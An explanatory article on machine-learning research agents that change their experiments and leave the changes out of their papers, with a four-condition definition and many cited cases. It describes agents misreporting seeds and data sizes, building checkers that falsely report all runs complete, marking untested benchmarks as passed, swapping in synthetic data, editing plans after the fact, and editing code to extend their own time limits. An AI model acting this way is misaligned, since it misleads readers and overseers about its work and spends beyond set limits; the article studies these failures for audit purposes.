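# Unreported deviations from experimental plans by machine-learning research agents

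## How a research agent gets from a plan to a paper

A machine-learning research agent is a language model with tools. It plans an experiment, writes and runs the code, and writes a paper on the result. For example, an agent might plan to train an image classifier on a full dataset of 50,000 pictures, once with each of three random seeds. It might then train on only 5,000 pictures with one seed, but report 50,000 pictures and three seeds in its paper.

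The agent changed the experiment while it was running code, perhaps for a decent reason such as a shortage of memory, and later left the change out when it wrote the paper. Researchers alter their plans all the time, and a small experiment doesn't mislead readers about its size if the paper says it was small. To see how a change can go unreported, one has to follow the work from file to file.

The problem is pressing in 2026 because agents now do a good part of the research inside the laboratories that build them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in September that Claude "led" about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, leading means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement,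 says that Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, and that Claude models themselves rated the level of automation, using about 15,000 tasks from the company's July records. The figure is therefore Anthropic's assessment of its own work, based on its own models' ratings. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that an outside investigation by METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, found that people remain in control and gain speed largely by using the models as research assistants. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

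### The experiment

A typical machine-learning experiment trains a model and measures how well it performs. During training, a program repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, measures the model's error on them, and adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to reduce that error. Each adjustment is a training step, and one pass through all the examples is an epoch. With 50,000 examples in batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 steps.

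The researcher first divides the data, and the usual dataset split has three parts. The model learns from the training set. The researcher uses the validation set to choose settings and leaves the test set unused until the end, because a model can score well on examples it was trained on without having learned anything general. The test score goes into the paper. It means little on its own, so the plan also names a baseline, an existing or simpler method that the researcher tests under the same conditions. The paper's claim is usually the gap between the two scores.

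A model's score also depends partly on chance. A random number generator determines the starting parameters and the order of the training examples, and the random seed is the number that initializes the generator. The same code run on the same data with a different seed gives a somewhat different score. Repeating an experiment with several seeds shows how much of a difference in scores could be due to chance. For this reason, Yamada, Lange and colleagues, in *The AI Scientist-v2*, had their research agent repeat its best experiments with different seeds and compute the mean and standard deviation.

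All this takes machine time. In the illustration, running the new method and the baseline for 5,000 steps on each of three seeds takes 30,000 steps. The reduced version, with a tenth of the pictures and one seed, takes 1,000 steps, a thirtieth as many. It still finishes without an error and produces one score per method.

The compute budget is the hardware and running time that an experiment may use. Budgets for research agents vary a lot. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent one graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip used for most training) with 48 gigabytes of memory for the main experiments. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. They set no time limit and provided eight much larger GPUs for each of the six problems that needed them. The 135 submissions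 took about 1,943 hours in total, or about 14 hours each.

An agent that exceeds its time or memory budget usually gets one of two errors. A timeout occurs when the system stops a process that has run past its allotted time. An out-of-memory error occurs when the model and the current batch do not fit in the GPU's memory. Either way, the run ends early and the agent gets an error message instead of a result.

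### The agent

A language model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or starting a job, and returns the output to the model, which then chooses the next action. One of the prompts in *Scientist World* (2026), for an agent that is reproducing published research, lists the steps in a single turn of this loop: review the logs, assess progress, edit the code, and submit the next job. The prompt also states that there is no human in the loop and forbids the agent from asking for confirmation. If an agent with such instructions gets an out-of-memory error, it has to decide by itself, in that turn, what to do about it.

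The model can use only what is in its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Lee and colleagues ran every model with a window of one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Code, logs and error messages from a long project can exceed even that. Many harnesses then compact the context by replacing the older part of the session with a summary. If the summary omits a detail, the model cannot use it unless the agent reopens the file that contains it. Files also remain available after a session ends. Lee and colleagues relaunched their agents in the same folder for up to five rounds, and each time had the agent assess the state of its work.

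Developers train such agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scorer rates the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. For some tasks the scorer can be a plain program, such as one that checks whether code passes its tests. No such program exists for a research paper, so developers and evaluators often use a language model as a judge, which grades the work against a list of criteria. Lee and colleagues had GPT-6-Astra, an OpenAI model, judge every submission four times. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of the same submissions, reports that the judge gives a verdict of pass, fail or undetermined on each criterion, with a written justification and pointers to the evidence.

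### The stages and the files between them

Research systems divide the work in different ways. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a pipeline that uses six agents for stages such as planning and evaluation, and a separate coding agent, Claude Code, for the coding and most of the writing. Zhang and colleagues let one agent do everything from the idea to the finished paper, with only a short guideline for each stage. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets up an eight-step workflow for reproducing published experiments. Each system keeps its work in files, and later stages depend on the files from earlier ones.

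| Stage | What passes on | Example of a file | System described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | The question, and hypotheses with datasets, baselines and metrics | `idea.md`, `hypotheses_suite.json` | Trehan and Chopra |
| Plan | Step-by-step tasks and clarifications of the method | `plan.md`, `agent.md` | Trehan and Chopra |
| Code | The program and its configuration | `main.py` | Yu and colleagues |
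| Runs | Logs and measured values | `metrics.json` | Yu and colleagues |
| Analysis | A comparison of the measured values with the baseline | `experiment_result.md` | Yu and colleagues |
| Paper | An outline, then a draft | `paper_outline.md` | Trehan and Chopra |

The configuration is the set of values the program reads when it starts, such as where the data is stored, how many examples to use, which seeds to use, and how many epochs to run. A log is the program's running output, often with a line every few steps.

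A plan may come from a person, the agent, or both. In *Into the Unknown*, a scientist proposes the research direction, and a task specification fixes parts of the experimental setting, lists what the agent may design, and defines success. The agent must submit a paper, its code, and its logs, including a training log for every seed. It must also submit its own plan file, timestamped before the evaluation runs. An outsider with all of these can compare what the scientist asked for, what the agent planned, and what was actually run.

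### Where a change can drop out of the record

A training program does not normally read the plan. The agent has to turn "full dataset, three seeds" into values in a configuration file or in a launcher, the script that starts the runs, and the program uses only those values. If the agent enters one seed, the program runs one seed without raising an error, and the plan file stays unchanged.

Lee and colleagues traced a case of this kind in the work of Claude-Fable-5, an Anthropic model. The agent planned to evaluate four families of kernels (a kind of mathematical function) at two values of a parameter, 6 and 7, but its launcher listed them only at 7. It then wrote a checker to confirm that all runs had finished, but took the checker's list of runs from the launcher instead of the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, even though four planned experiments had never started. The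 agent kept trusting the checker in its later reviews.

Trehan and Chopra's coding agent made up hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each training step) as it wrote each script, instead of looking them up in the planning files. The person overseeing the project was then unsure what conditions the experiments had run under.

Crashes can also lead to deviations from the plan, because the agent must change something before it can continue. Yu and colleagues describe an agent that runs out of memory and shrinks its input images from 256 by 256 pixels to 64 by 64. The program now fits into memory, but it tests the method on much coarser images. The agent could instead have processed fewer images at a time and added up their gradients before each training step, which saves memory without changing the images. The harness registers either repair as a code edit followed by a run that finishes.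 Unless the agent amends the plan, only the code and the trajectory (the full record of the agent's messages and actions) show which repair it chose.

An agent can change the main method as well as details like image size. In one of Trehan and Chopra's projects, the plan was to combine a world model, which learns to predict how an environment will behave, with a particular tree-search planner. With 1% of the training steps done and the run close to the computing service's limits, the agent announced a "new strategy" and began rewriting the script around a simpler, more familiar method. The project failed during evaluation and never became a paper. If it had gone further, the idea note and the plan would still have described the tree search.

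Trying the code on a handful of examples before the long run is good practice, and the workflow of Yu and colleagues includes such a check on five to ten samples. But a trial run carries a risk that is easy to miss, because it can leave behind a results file of the same form as the real one. Trehan and Chopra observed their agent choosing a "sample" or "test" mode at points in long tasks where the plan called for the full job, which caused failures later in the pipeline.

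When the runs end, the logs may hold thousands of lines and the results file only a few numbers. An accuracy of 0.91 looks the same whether it came from 50,000 images or 5,000, and whether the file also records the number of images and the seeds depends on the code the agent wrote. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) shows the workspace of one system, Xcientist, which passes a single structured results file to the later stages and keeps the execution traces in a separate folder. This arrangement is sensible because raw logs are hard to write a paper from, but a writing agent that opens only the results file sees only what the earlier code saved there.

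The paper needs a description of the method as well as numbers, and the plan already contains one in finished prose. An agent that takes its method section from the plan and its table from the results file will produce the paper in the opening illustration. Each statement in that paper matches some file in the workspace, but combining them is a mistake. The paper's accuracy therefore depends heavily on which files the agent opens. In Trehan and Chopra's pipeline, each agent received a list of the files and chose which to read. When outlining a paper, the agent neglected the early idea and hypothesis files and relied on recent ones, and the result read like a list of experiments with no motivation. That agent lost track of the original purpose, and an agent that skips the configuration and logs can lose track of the number of seeds in the same way.

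The last hand-over is from the workspace to the reader. Zhang and colleagues had reviewers judge the same papers under two conditions. In manuscript-only review, the reviewer sees only the text and cannot tell from a method section copied from the plan that the run was shorter than planned. In artifact-aware review, the reviewer can also open the code, logs and result files. These reviewers were also agents, and Zhang and colleagues gave them read-only access so that they could not alter the evidence.

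Outside such studies, readers often receive only part of the workspace. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found that 83% of the systems it covered release their code but only 38% release seeds and execution traces. Readers cannot tell from the code alone whether it was actually run on 50,000 pictures with three seeds. As the survey points out, an agent that reproduced a number and one that only wrote plausible code can leave the same files in a repository.

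## What counts as an unreported deviation

An agent that trains on 5,000 images and reports 50,000 has plainly misreported its experiment. Many real cases are harder to judge, because the agent mentioned the change in some file, the plan was vague, or the change made no difference to the result. Counting unreported deviations requires a definition that also settles these cases.

### Four conditions

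Treat the plan as a set of constraints, C. Each constraint c is one thing that the plan fixes about the experiment, such as "train on all 50,000 pictures". Yu and colleagues formalise published experiments in this way. Their constraints cover the components that the method must contain, the procedure (for example the amount of data and the training settings), and the evaluation, including its metrics and hypotheses. A report contains an unreported deviation if all of the following hold for at least one c:

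1. The plan fixed c before the run.
2. The run violated c.
3. The violation is material, meaning that it would change what an informed reader infers from the result.
4. The report states or implies that c held.

Yu and colleagues, whose ABE-Ralph framework audits runs against such constraints, call much the same thing a "methodological hallucination" and also describe the shortcuts as deceptive. Both terms suggest a cause for the deviation, but an auditor can apply the four conditions without knowing what the agent noticed or wanted.

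A deviation has to be judged against a prior plan, because a critic can always think of a better experiment. If the plan specified one seed and the agent ran one seed, the evidence is weak, but the agent did not deviate. Plans can also allow some leeway. Lee and colleagues gave their agents some task specifications that allowed shorter training or smaller side tests, and the auditors who read the trajectories did not count it against agents that used these options.

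The run must also actually violate the plan, and a change to the code may not do that. The better repair for an out-of-memory error, adding up gradients over smaller groups of pictures, is a change of this kind. Suppose the plan fixes a batch of 100 pictures and the GPU can hold only 25. The agent computes the average gradient (the direction in which to adjust the parameters) on each of four micro-batches, then averages the four:

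(g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄) / 4 = g

Here g is the gradient that the full batch of 100 would have given, so the training step is the same apart from rounding. The batch size, the picture size and the number of steps all match the plan, so the agent has nothing to disclose. A common exception is a network with batch normalisation, which rescales values using the average of the pictures processed together, because that average now covers 25 pictures instead of 100. Cutting the batch itself to 25 without adding steps is different, because the model then trains on a quarter as many pictures. Shrinking the pictures, the bad repair in Yu and colleagues' example, breaks the plan under any interpretation.

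Every paper leaves things out, but the materiality requirement mostly prevents this from making every author guilty. A violation is material if learning the truth about c would lead the reader to draw a different conclusion or to hold the same one with less confidence. Renaming a folder is therefore not material. Running one seed instead of three is material even if the average score would have been the same, because the reader takes the reported score for an average and has no information about its spread.

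Lee and colleagues' audit contains a borderline case. Claude-Opus-4.8 was comparing methods for choosing where to take the next measurement in an experiment, and the protocol required ten seeds per method. The agent ran one baseline only once. That baseline measures points on a regular grid and involves no randomness, so nine more runs would have produced the same numbers. The auditors still marked a reduction because the protocol literally required the repeats. Readers lose nothing from the missing runs, so the reduction is not an unreported deviation under the definition used here. However, the agent also incorrectly recorded that every method, including the grid, had ten seeds.

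Other omissions, such as leaving out the GPU model, are harmless because readers infer nothing from them. But when researchers write "we trained on" and name a standard dataset, they mean the whole training set, and error bars around a mean imply repeated runs. An agent can therefore misreport c without writing a false sentence about it. If the definition counted violations regardless of what the report stated or implied, it would also include every experiment that an author openly cut down.

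### The change and the silence

Whether the agent kept to the plan and whether it reported accurately are separate questions, and together they give four combinations.

| | Accurate report | Inaccurate report |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan kept** | The agent trains on 50,000 pictures with three seeds and reports that. | The agent trains on 50,000 pictures with three seeds and reports five seeds. |
| **Plan broken** | The agent trains on 5,000 pictures with one seed and reports that. | The agent trains on 5,000 pictures with one seed and reports 50,000 pictures and three seeds. |

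An unreported deviation requires both a departure from the plan and an inaccurate report. A report can also be inaccurate when the plan was followed. In the grid task, Claude-Opus-4.8 wrote in a note that it had abandoned a construction named in its plan, then checked and found that the construction it had been using all along was the one in the plan. If it had left the note in, readers might have discounted the result because of a deviation that didn't happen.

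An agent usually changes the experiment in the code and fails to report the change later, in the paper, so the two can have different causes. A shortage of GPU memory can explain why the agent used 5,000 pictures instead of the planned 50,000, but not why the method section still gives the planned number. The agent may not have decided to omit the change at all, for example if it drafted the method section from the plan before the runs had finished. The two problems also need different remedies. A larger GPU might have prevented the change, while writing the method section from the configuration file would make the report accurate without making the experiment larger.

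Research must adapt, and the definition allows any change that the report makes clear. Lee and colleagues accept that cutting the scope of a study can be reasonable, and the scientists who edited their task specifications took a similar view. One draft, for a task on neural networks that solve differential equations, prohibited most changes to the network's architecture. The scientist revised it to let the agent change the architecture if it gave a reason, disclosed the change, tested the method with and without it, and gave the competing methods the same compute. Disclosure was required in this task but was not enough, because readers may still be unable to tell what caused an improvement when a change is openly reported. Disclosure does let them see this weakness in the experiment.

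The specification for another task, on simulating plasma waves with a quantum computer, allowed the agent to extend its range of test values after seeing results, as long as it reported the change explicitly in the paper. The specification prohibited "silent restatement" and classed a silent deviation combined with a claim of compliance as "a deception by misrepresentation". That phrase accurately describes the effect on the reader, but it doesn't establish that the agent intended to deceive. While working on this task, the model Kimi-K3 replaced a required reference calculation with a different one after many attempts, and the auditors concluded that the record did not establish deception.

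### Neighbouring faults

Fabrication means reporting a number or an experiment that never existed. For example, an agent fabricates a result if it never trains the baseline but enters 0.87 in the baseline's row. *Beyond fabrication* separates this from misattribution, in which the agent produced the number in a different run, on a different metric or for a different experiment. An agent that copies a validation score into the column for test scores has misattributed that score.

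An unreported deviation can occur even when the reported number is real and copied correctly. In the running illustration, the reduced run produced the accuracy in the paper, and the agent may have copied it from the right line of the right file, but the description of the experiment is false. Misattribution and deviation can still look identical in the paper. Suppose the agent reports the score of a short trial as the score of the full run. If it also completed the full run, it followed the plan but reported the wrong number, whereas if it never did the full run, it deviated from the plan without reporting it.

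In selective reporting, an agent runs many variants and reports only the favourable ones. *Beyond fabrication* summarises a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. Each of those runs could have followed its plan exactly, but selective reporting is also a deviation when the plan specifies what the agent must report, as in the plasma task, which required every planned test value to appear in the main results.

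An honest bug is harder to separate from other unreported deviations, because the definition does not depend on whether the agent knew about the change. Claude-Fable-5 was building a model of the forces between atoms and reported that it ran 1.6 times as fast as an established one, at 190 microseconds per atom and step against 305. The comparison was meant to be like for like, but the agent had given its own model eight processor threads and the other model one. When it later repeated the measurement with one thread each, the figures were about 276 and 297, an advantage of about 8%, and it recorded the mistake in its log. If the agent had submitted the first figures as a matched comparison, the case would have met all four conditions even though the agent had not chosen to change anything, and the reader would have been misled just as much as by a deliberate change. A bug therefore differs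 from other deviations only in its cause, which matters to anyone trying to explain or prevent the behaviour. The difference also matters once the agent finds the bug, because it is then choosing whether to report it.

A disclosed reduction, such as "we used 5,000 of the 50,000 planned pictures because of limited compute", is not an unreported deviation. It meets every condition except the one about what the report implies. How clearly the agent must disclose the change is a separate question.

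### Degrees of disclosure

Disclosure works only if it reaches the people who rely on the claim. The plasma task therefore required the agent to disclose, in the paper's methodology or experimental setup section, any departure from the fixed parts of the setting.

The least disclosed changes appear only as a value in a configuration file. A comment or a log entry is slightly better. In a quantum computing task, Claude-Opus-4.8 had to run its method on four benchmarks, each with two layouts of connections between qubits (the units of a quantum computer). For the two benchmarks that needed the most compute, it skipped one of the layouts and copied the figures from circuits it had already run. It argued that the circuits had to be identical, having confirmed this on the other two benchmarks. It explained the substitution in its log of attempts and in a comment in the script that produces the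 paper's numbers, but its final checklist marked all four benchmarks as passed on both layouts.

The argument may well be correct, and if so, the copied figures are too. But a reader who sees them beside measured ones would infer that the agent had tested the equivalence on all four benchmarks, when it had tested only two. The substitution is therefore material, if only mildly. Reviewers who check the artifacts can learn about it from the log entry, but those who read only the manuscript can't. Unless the paper itself marks the copied figures, the deviation counts as unreported for its readers.

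A limitation stated on the last page reaches only readers who finish the paper, and whether it is enough depends on what the abstract claims. Suppose a paper discloses only on its last page that the experiment used 5,000 pictures and one seed. If the abstract reads "our method improves accuracy by two points", it is too confident, but the paper does disclose the change, though badly. If the abstract claims results "on the full dataset over three seeds", it is false, even though the last page contradicts it. An auditor should count the second paper as containing an unreported deviation, because people often read, quote and search abstracts without seeing the rest of the paper.

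An agent can also report the value it used without mentioning that the plan required a different one. In a task on learning small image patterns called filters, GLM-5.3 read that the colour experiments needed 64 filters. It estimated that six runs would take 30 hours, considered whether that was too slow, and used 16 filters with fewer and smaller images. The auditors found no deadline and no failed attempt at full scale. The agent's final message listed 16 filters among the settings, so it did not imply that the agent had used 64, but a reader would need the assignment to see that the experiment had been scaled down. A full disclosure would give the planned value, the actual value and the reason for the change next to the affected result.

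### Vague, rewritten and self-written plans

An auditor should count a run as a deviation only if it violates the plan on every reasonable reading. If the plan is to test "on several datasets", a run on one dataset violates it and a run on three does not, even if five would have been better. This complicates comparisons between agents, because an agent that writes vague plans will seem to deviate less than one that commits to exact numbers. A lost log also does not prove that an agent skipped a run, for the same reason that *Beyond fabrication* warns against treating a claim as false just because a check failed to verify it.

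A reasonable reading of a constraint has to respect its purpose. Another plasma task was to find settings in which a simulator fails for fundamental reasons, and the failure had to persist across grid resolutions. This requirement matters because a failure that disappears on a finer grid is an artefact of the grid. GLM-5.3 saw a failure at all three grid spacings it studied. It also noted how fine the grid would have to be to avoid the failure, and reasoned that the result met the requirement "literally". The auditors rightly treated this as a reduction in scope, since an informed reader would take persistence as evidence of a fundamental limit, and the agent already had a reason to think there was none.

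An agent can also change the plan to fit the experiment. Kimi-K3's plan file for the quantum plasma task contradicted itself. One entry had the simulation start with a small disturbance, and another had it start without one. The script for the main runs started without one. When the agent noticed the conflict, it edited the plan to match the script and said it was "fixing" the plan. The edit may have been an innocent correction, since no run could have satisfied both entries. But if an edited plan counted as the plan, an agent could remove any deviation by editing the plan to match the run. C must therefore be the plan as it stood when the runs began, which is why Lee and colleagues require a timestamp on the plan file. The agent can still amend the plan later if it keeps the old version and reports the amendment.

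In that case, as in many others, the agent had written the plan itself. An agent has more freedom to change its own plan, since it needs no one's permission, but the plan still matters to readers. An author who commits to an analysis in advance cannot choose the most flattering one afterwards, so a paper gains credibility by describing its analysis as fixed in advance. If the agent then departs from the plan without reporting it, that credibility is undeserved. A paper that makes no such claim and describes the actual runs accurately does not mislead readers about them, even if an early plan file in the workspace describes something else.

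### When someone assigned the work

It is less clear that disclosure is enough for assigned work. Lee and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, was open about its shortfall. Its new method beat the baseline when fitted to 80% of the data and tested on the rest, but did worse than the baseline when fitted to the full dataset. The agent made substantial attempts to improve the method, then acknowledged that it also missed a strict target for learning from little data and performed worse on all three of the other materials used to test transfer. Instead of developing the method further, the agent wrote the paper around these results and checked that its experimental records were complete. Complete records help show that a paper matches its runs, but have no bearing on whether the method met its targets.

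This is not an unreported deviation. "Beat the baseline" is a target, which an agent can't simply carry out like an instruction to use three seeds. Missing the target is a result, and the agent reported it. Building the paper on the favourable 80% test and leaving out the full dataset would have misled readers badly. Lee and colleagues fault the agent for insufficient backtracking, because it recognised an unmet requirement and documented it instead of trying further to fix it, even though it had no time limit.

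An agent can also cut the work it was assigned and disclose the change. GLM-5.3 was simulating cascades, the chains of collisions that follow when a fast particle knocks an atom out of place. Its plan file listed 25 repetitions and 12 energies, which would make 300 simulations if it repeated every energy 25 times, but the agent recorded "46/46 cascades completed". It noticed the mismatch with the plan and decided this was within the rules because its log and paper disclosed the refinements. The auditors still marked the run for reducing its scope.

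Both judgements can be correct, because the agent owes different things to different people. It owes readers an accurate account, which disclosure provides. It owes the person who assigned the work the experiment they asked for, and disclosing that it ran 46 simulations doesn't supply the rest. That person may have needed the missing energies for a decision, or may have preferred to wait another week. Where the agent can ask, it should do so before making the cut. In a system like *Scientist World*, whose prompt forbids requests for confirmation, the best it can do is disclose the cut prominently and without delay.

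An evaluator should therefore give separate verdicts on whether the report was accurate and whether the agent did the assigned work. Lee and colleagues do this by grading integrity separately from completeness and success. A combined grade would treat GPT-5.6-Sol's open account of a failed method the same as a paper that hid the failure.

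## What agents change, and what each change does to the result

After finding that an agent departed from its plan, an evaluator needs to work out how the departure affected the result. Some changes only make a score less precise, while others bias it or leave the agent answering a different question from the one planned.

Much of the evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, whose agents reproduced 30 well-known methods from 12 areas of machine learning. The agents had limited compute. The published sample list of constraints, for a task on finding passages that answer a question, allows one laptop GPU with 8 gigabytes of memory and at most 18 hours of GPU time. It also allows smaller batches and fewer epochs than the original paper used, so such reductions did not always break the plan.

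The evidence has weaknesses. Yu and colleagues describe several cases in both a summary table and an appendix, and the two versions sometimes disagree. They also call one group of changes "silent" but rarely show what the agent's report said about them. Their software assigns that label by searching the verification results for phrases such as "from scratch". A match can show that the agent changed something, but not that its report left the change out.

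### Different data, or less of it

Agents tend to change the data when the planned dataset is unavailable or too large for their time and memory limits. Sometimes they change it for no recorded reason. One of the 30 tasks was to reproduce BERT, a language model that researchers fine-tune, or train a little further, for a particular job. The plan was to fine-tune it on three tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests: MNLI, QQP and MRPC. The agent started from the pretrained model, as planned, but fine-tuned it on tasks it chose itself. It reported a result only for SST-2, a dataset for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative.

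The three planned tasks all require the model to compare two sentences, such as deciding whether one follows from the other, while SST-2 presents one sentence at a time. A good score on SST-2 is therefore weak evidence about the ability the planned tasks measure. A paper that called this a GLUE result would still sound right, because SST-2 also belongs to GLUE.

An agent can also generate its own data. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026), a study of integrity violations by research agents, summarises two earlier findings. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah found undocumented subsampling and undocumented synthetic data in existing systems. Yang, Liu and Xu found that models given infeasible tasks generated synthetic substitutes, sometimes without disclosing it. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing agents' papers against their code, uses the category "fabricated datasets"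 for papers that name a dataset when the code generates synthetic data or uses only a small part of the real one.

Replacing a dataset with synthetic data damages the result differently from using a subset of it. With synthetic data, the agent writes the rule that connects the inputs to the labels, and a method scores well if it recovers that rule. Suppose an agent can't download a set of animal photographs and instead generates "cats" that are slightly brighter than its "dogs". A classifier then only has to measure brightness, so 99% accuracy is no evidence of how well it would classify real photographs. A subset at least consists of real examples, and its effect depends on whether the agent cut the test set or the training set.

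A smaller test set makes the score noisier. If a model gets a fraction p of n randomly chosen test items right, the standard error of that fraction, which is roughly the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points, on 10,000 test items and about 2.8 points on 200. If a new method is truly 2 points better than the baseline, that gain is five times the standard error of a single score on 10,000 items and clearly visible. On 200 items, the same gain is smaller than one standard error and could easily be luck.

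Testing both methods on the same items makes the comparison more reliable, but a 2-point gain on 200 items could still easily be due to chance. Suppose the methods disagree on 20 items, and the new method is right on 12 of those and the baseline on 8. That four-item lead is the 2-point gain, but 20 tosses of a fair coin split 12 to 8 or more unevenly about half the time. On 10,000 items, the same proportions would give a split of 600 to 400, which 1,000 tosses of a fair coin would almost never produce.

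These figures assume that the agent picked the 200 items at random. An agent short on time is more likely to take the first 200, and if the file is sorted by class or difficulty, the score will be biased as well as noisy.

Cutting the training set shifts the score itself. The model learns from fewer examples and usually does worse, but some methods suffer more than others, so the cut can change which one wins. A second illustration uses two invented methods whose error rates depend on the number of training examples, n:

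first method: 0.20 + 1/√n

second method: 0.10 + 3/√n

The constant is the error that remains no matter how much data the method gets, and the other term shrinks as the data grows. The second method needs more data before it performs well, but it eventually reaches a lower error.

| Training examples | Error of the first method | Error of the second method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
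| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

If one method is better with 100 examples but a second is better with 10,000, an agent that planned to use 10,000 and used 100 would report that the first method is better. Repeating the small experiment with more seeds would only confirm, more precisely, that the first method is better with 100 examples.

Cutting from 50,000 examples to 5,000, however, would not change the ranking of these two methods, because both sizes are above the crossing at 400. It would only shrink the second method's measured lead from 9 points to about 7. But an agent doesn't know where two real methods cross until someone has measured them at several sizes.

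Yu and colleagues report results that seem to reverse the original findings. One involves ViT, an image classifier that assumes less about the structure of images than the older convolutional networks do and compensates by pretraining on a very large collection. The agent skipped the pretraining and trained ViT from scratch on a small dataset. ViT's accuracy was 20 points lower, and the convolutional networks beat it. This is probably a correct finding about small datasets, but it doesn't test the original claim, which assumes large-scale pretraining.

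The other concerns U-Net, a network that marks regions in medical images. It compresses an image through several layers and then rebuilds it, and according to the plan, its designers claim that the full depth is needed. In a run with little data, a version with fewer layers did better than the full one. The appendix describes the better network as this shallower U-Net, whereas the summary table refers to "simple encoders", but in both versions a simpler network did better on little data. That is a common outcome, since a larger network has more parameters and can more easily memorise a small training set. The agent also left out key medical benchmarks, so it had no result at a scale where depth might have helped.

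### Smaller models and coarser inputs

An agent can also save memory and time without changing the data, by shrinking the model or the inputs. Yu and colleagues observed this in Claude Code, which they compared with their own system under the same written constraints. When parameters didn't match or the code was slow to compile, Claude Code often bypassed convolutional blocks (the layers that pick out local patterns in an image) or lowered the resolution of the images. The program then finished without an error.

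Reducing images from 256 by 256 pixels to 64 by 64, as in the out-of-memory example, merges every 16 pixels into one. A crack in a metal part that was two pixels wide is now half a pixel wide and may disappear into the background. If the experiment compares two methods for finding cracks, the agent may well give both the same coarse images. A method whose advantage is detecting fine detail will then lose that advantage, and the two scores will move closer together or change places, even though the comparison looks fair.

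Shrinking the model raises a similar problem. Suppose a plan compares the speed of two algorithms for learning image filters and calls for 100 filters, but the agent uses 25. If one algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of filters and the other's grows with the square of that number, then at 100 filters the first takes four times as long as it did at 25, and the second takes 16 times as long. Someone who needs 100 filters could easily choose the wrong algorithm based on a comparison at 25.

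If an agent makes several cuts at once, a reader also can't tell which one changed the result. Yu and colleagues give the example of an agent that responds to an out-of-memory error by shrinking the training set and removing some of the network's connections. If the score then drops by ten points, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from the method.

### Shorter training

PEGASUS is a model that writes summaries. It differs from its competitors in its pretraining, in which its developers removed important sentences from a very large number of documents and trained the model to write them back in. The claim to be reproduced was that this pretraining produces a better summariser than competing models. The plan was to download the pretrained parameters (a checkpoint) and fine-tune them.

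When the PEGASUS checkpoint failed to download, the agent instead trained the model from random parameters for three epochs on 50,000 samples. PEGASUS then scored 32% below BERT and 55% below BART, two other language models, whereas the original paper had ranked it first. The agent also left out XSum, one of the planned summarisation datasets.

Dropping the pretraining was a more serious change than training for only three epochs. If the PEGASUS plan was like the sample that Yu and colleagues print, it allowed short training runs. But it can't have allowed the agent to drop the pretraining, because the experiment was supposed to test it. The run instead measured how quickly a large network learns to summarise from scratch. And if BERT and BART started from their own pretrained checkpoints, the agent compared a model that had no pretraining with two that did.

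The original problem can be as small as a failed download, as it was here. The agent could have tried another copy of the checkpoint, or stopped and reported that the experiment was impossible without it. Instead, it trained the model from scratch and produced a full set of scores that look like evidence against PEGASUS.

Cutting the number of training steps also distorts the result, even when the starting point is right. Methods learn at different speeds, so their error curves can cross as training continues, just as they can cross as the amount of data grows, and a short run favours methods that learn quickly at first. Many training programs also gradually reduce the size of each adjustment over the planned number of steps. If an agent stops such a program a tenth of the way through, the adjustments are still large, and the model will usually score worse than one from a run designed to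 be short.

### A longer time limit

An agent that runs out of time can also change the time limit. In 2024, Chris Lu, Cong Lu and colleagues reported in *The AI Scientist* that their system, the predecessor of Yamada and colleagues' system, sometimes responded to experiments that ran too long by trying to edit the code to extend the limit, instead of making the experiments run faster.

This is the opposite of a scope reduction, because it loosens a constraint on the agent and leaves the experiment at its full size. It might give a better result than cutting the experiment would have. The most obvious harm is that the people who set the limit lose control over what the agent spends.

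Siow and colleagues designed their study so they could observe such overruns. Their task descriptions stated a budget of 24 hours, but they did not enforce it. An agent could run for up to 48 hours and use one GPU more than its allowance. An agent with an allowance of one GPU could therefore use up to four times the planned compute.

An overrun harms the result when the claim depends on the compute budget. Suppose a paper reports that a new method beats the baseline "within 24 hours on one GPU", but the new method had four times that much compute. The gain may come from the extra training, which might have helped the baseline just as much. Even without a baseline, a reader who wants to use the method will expect it to take a quarter of the compute it does. If the plan set the limit only to keep the electricity bill down and the paper makes no claim about compute, the overrun breaks the plan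 without misleading readers about the result.

### A simpler method under the old name

When the planned method is hard to implement or too slow, an agent may replace it with one that works. Trehan and Chopra give the fullest account of such a replacement, in their WM-1 project, where the coding agent dropped the planned tree search.

The plan for WM-1 combined two published ideas, a stochastic world model and a differentiable tree search. The world model predicts several possible outcomes of an action instead of one average outcome, and the search looks ahead through these predictions to choose an action. Because the search is differentiable, training can trace a bad decision back through it and adjust the world model that led to it. This was meant to make the model most accurate about the outcomes that matter for decisions. In the agent's example, a robot on slippery ice would learn to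 stay away from a pit even though it seldom slips, because a single slip could make it fall in. A researcher who worked on one of the source papers thought the idea worthwhile but warned that it would need a lot of computation and be hard to debug.

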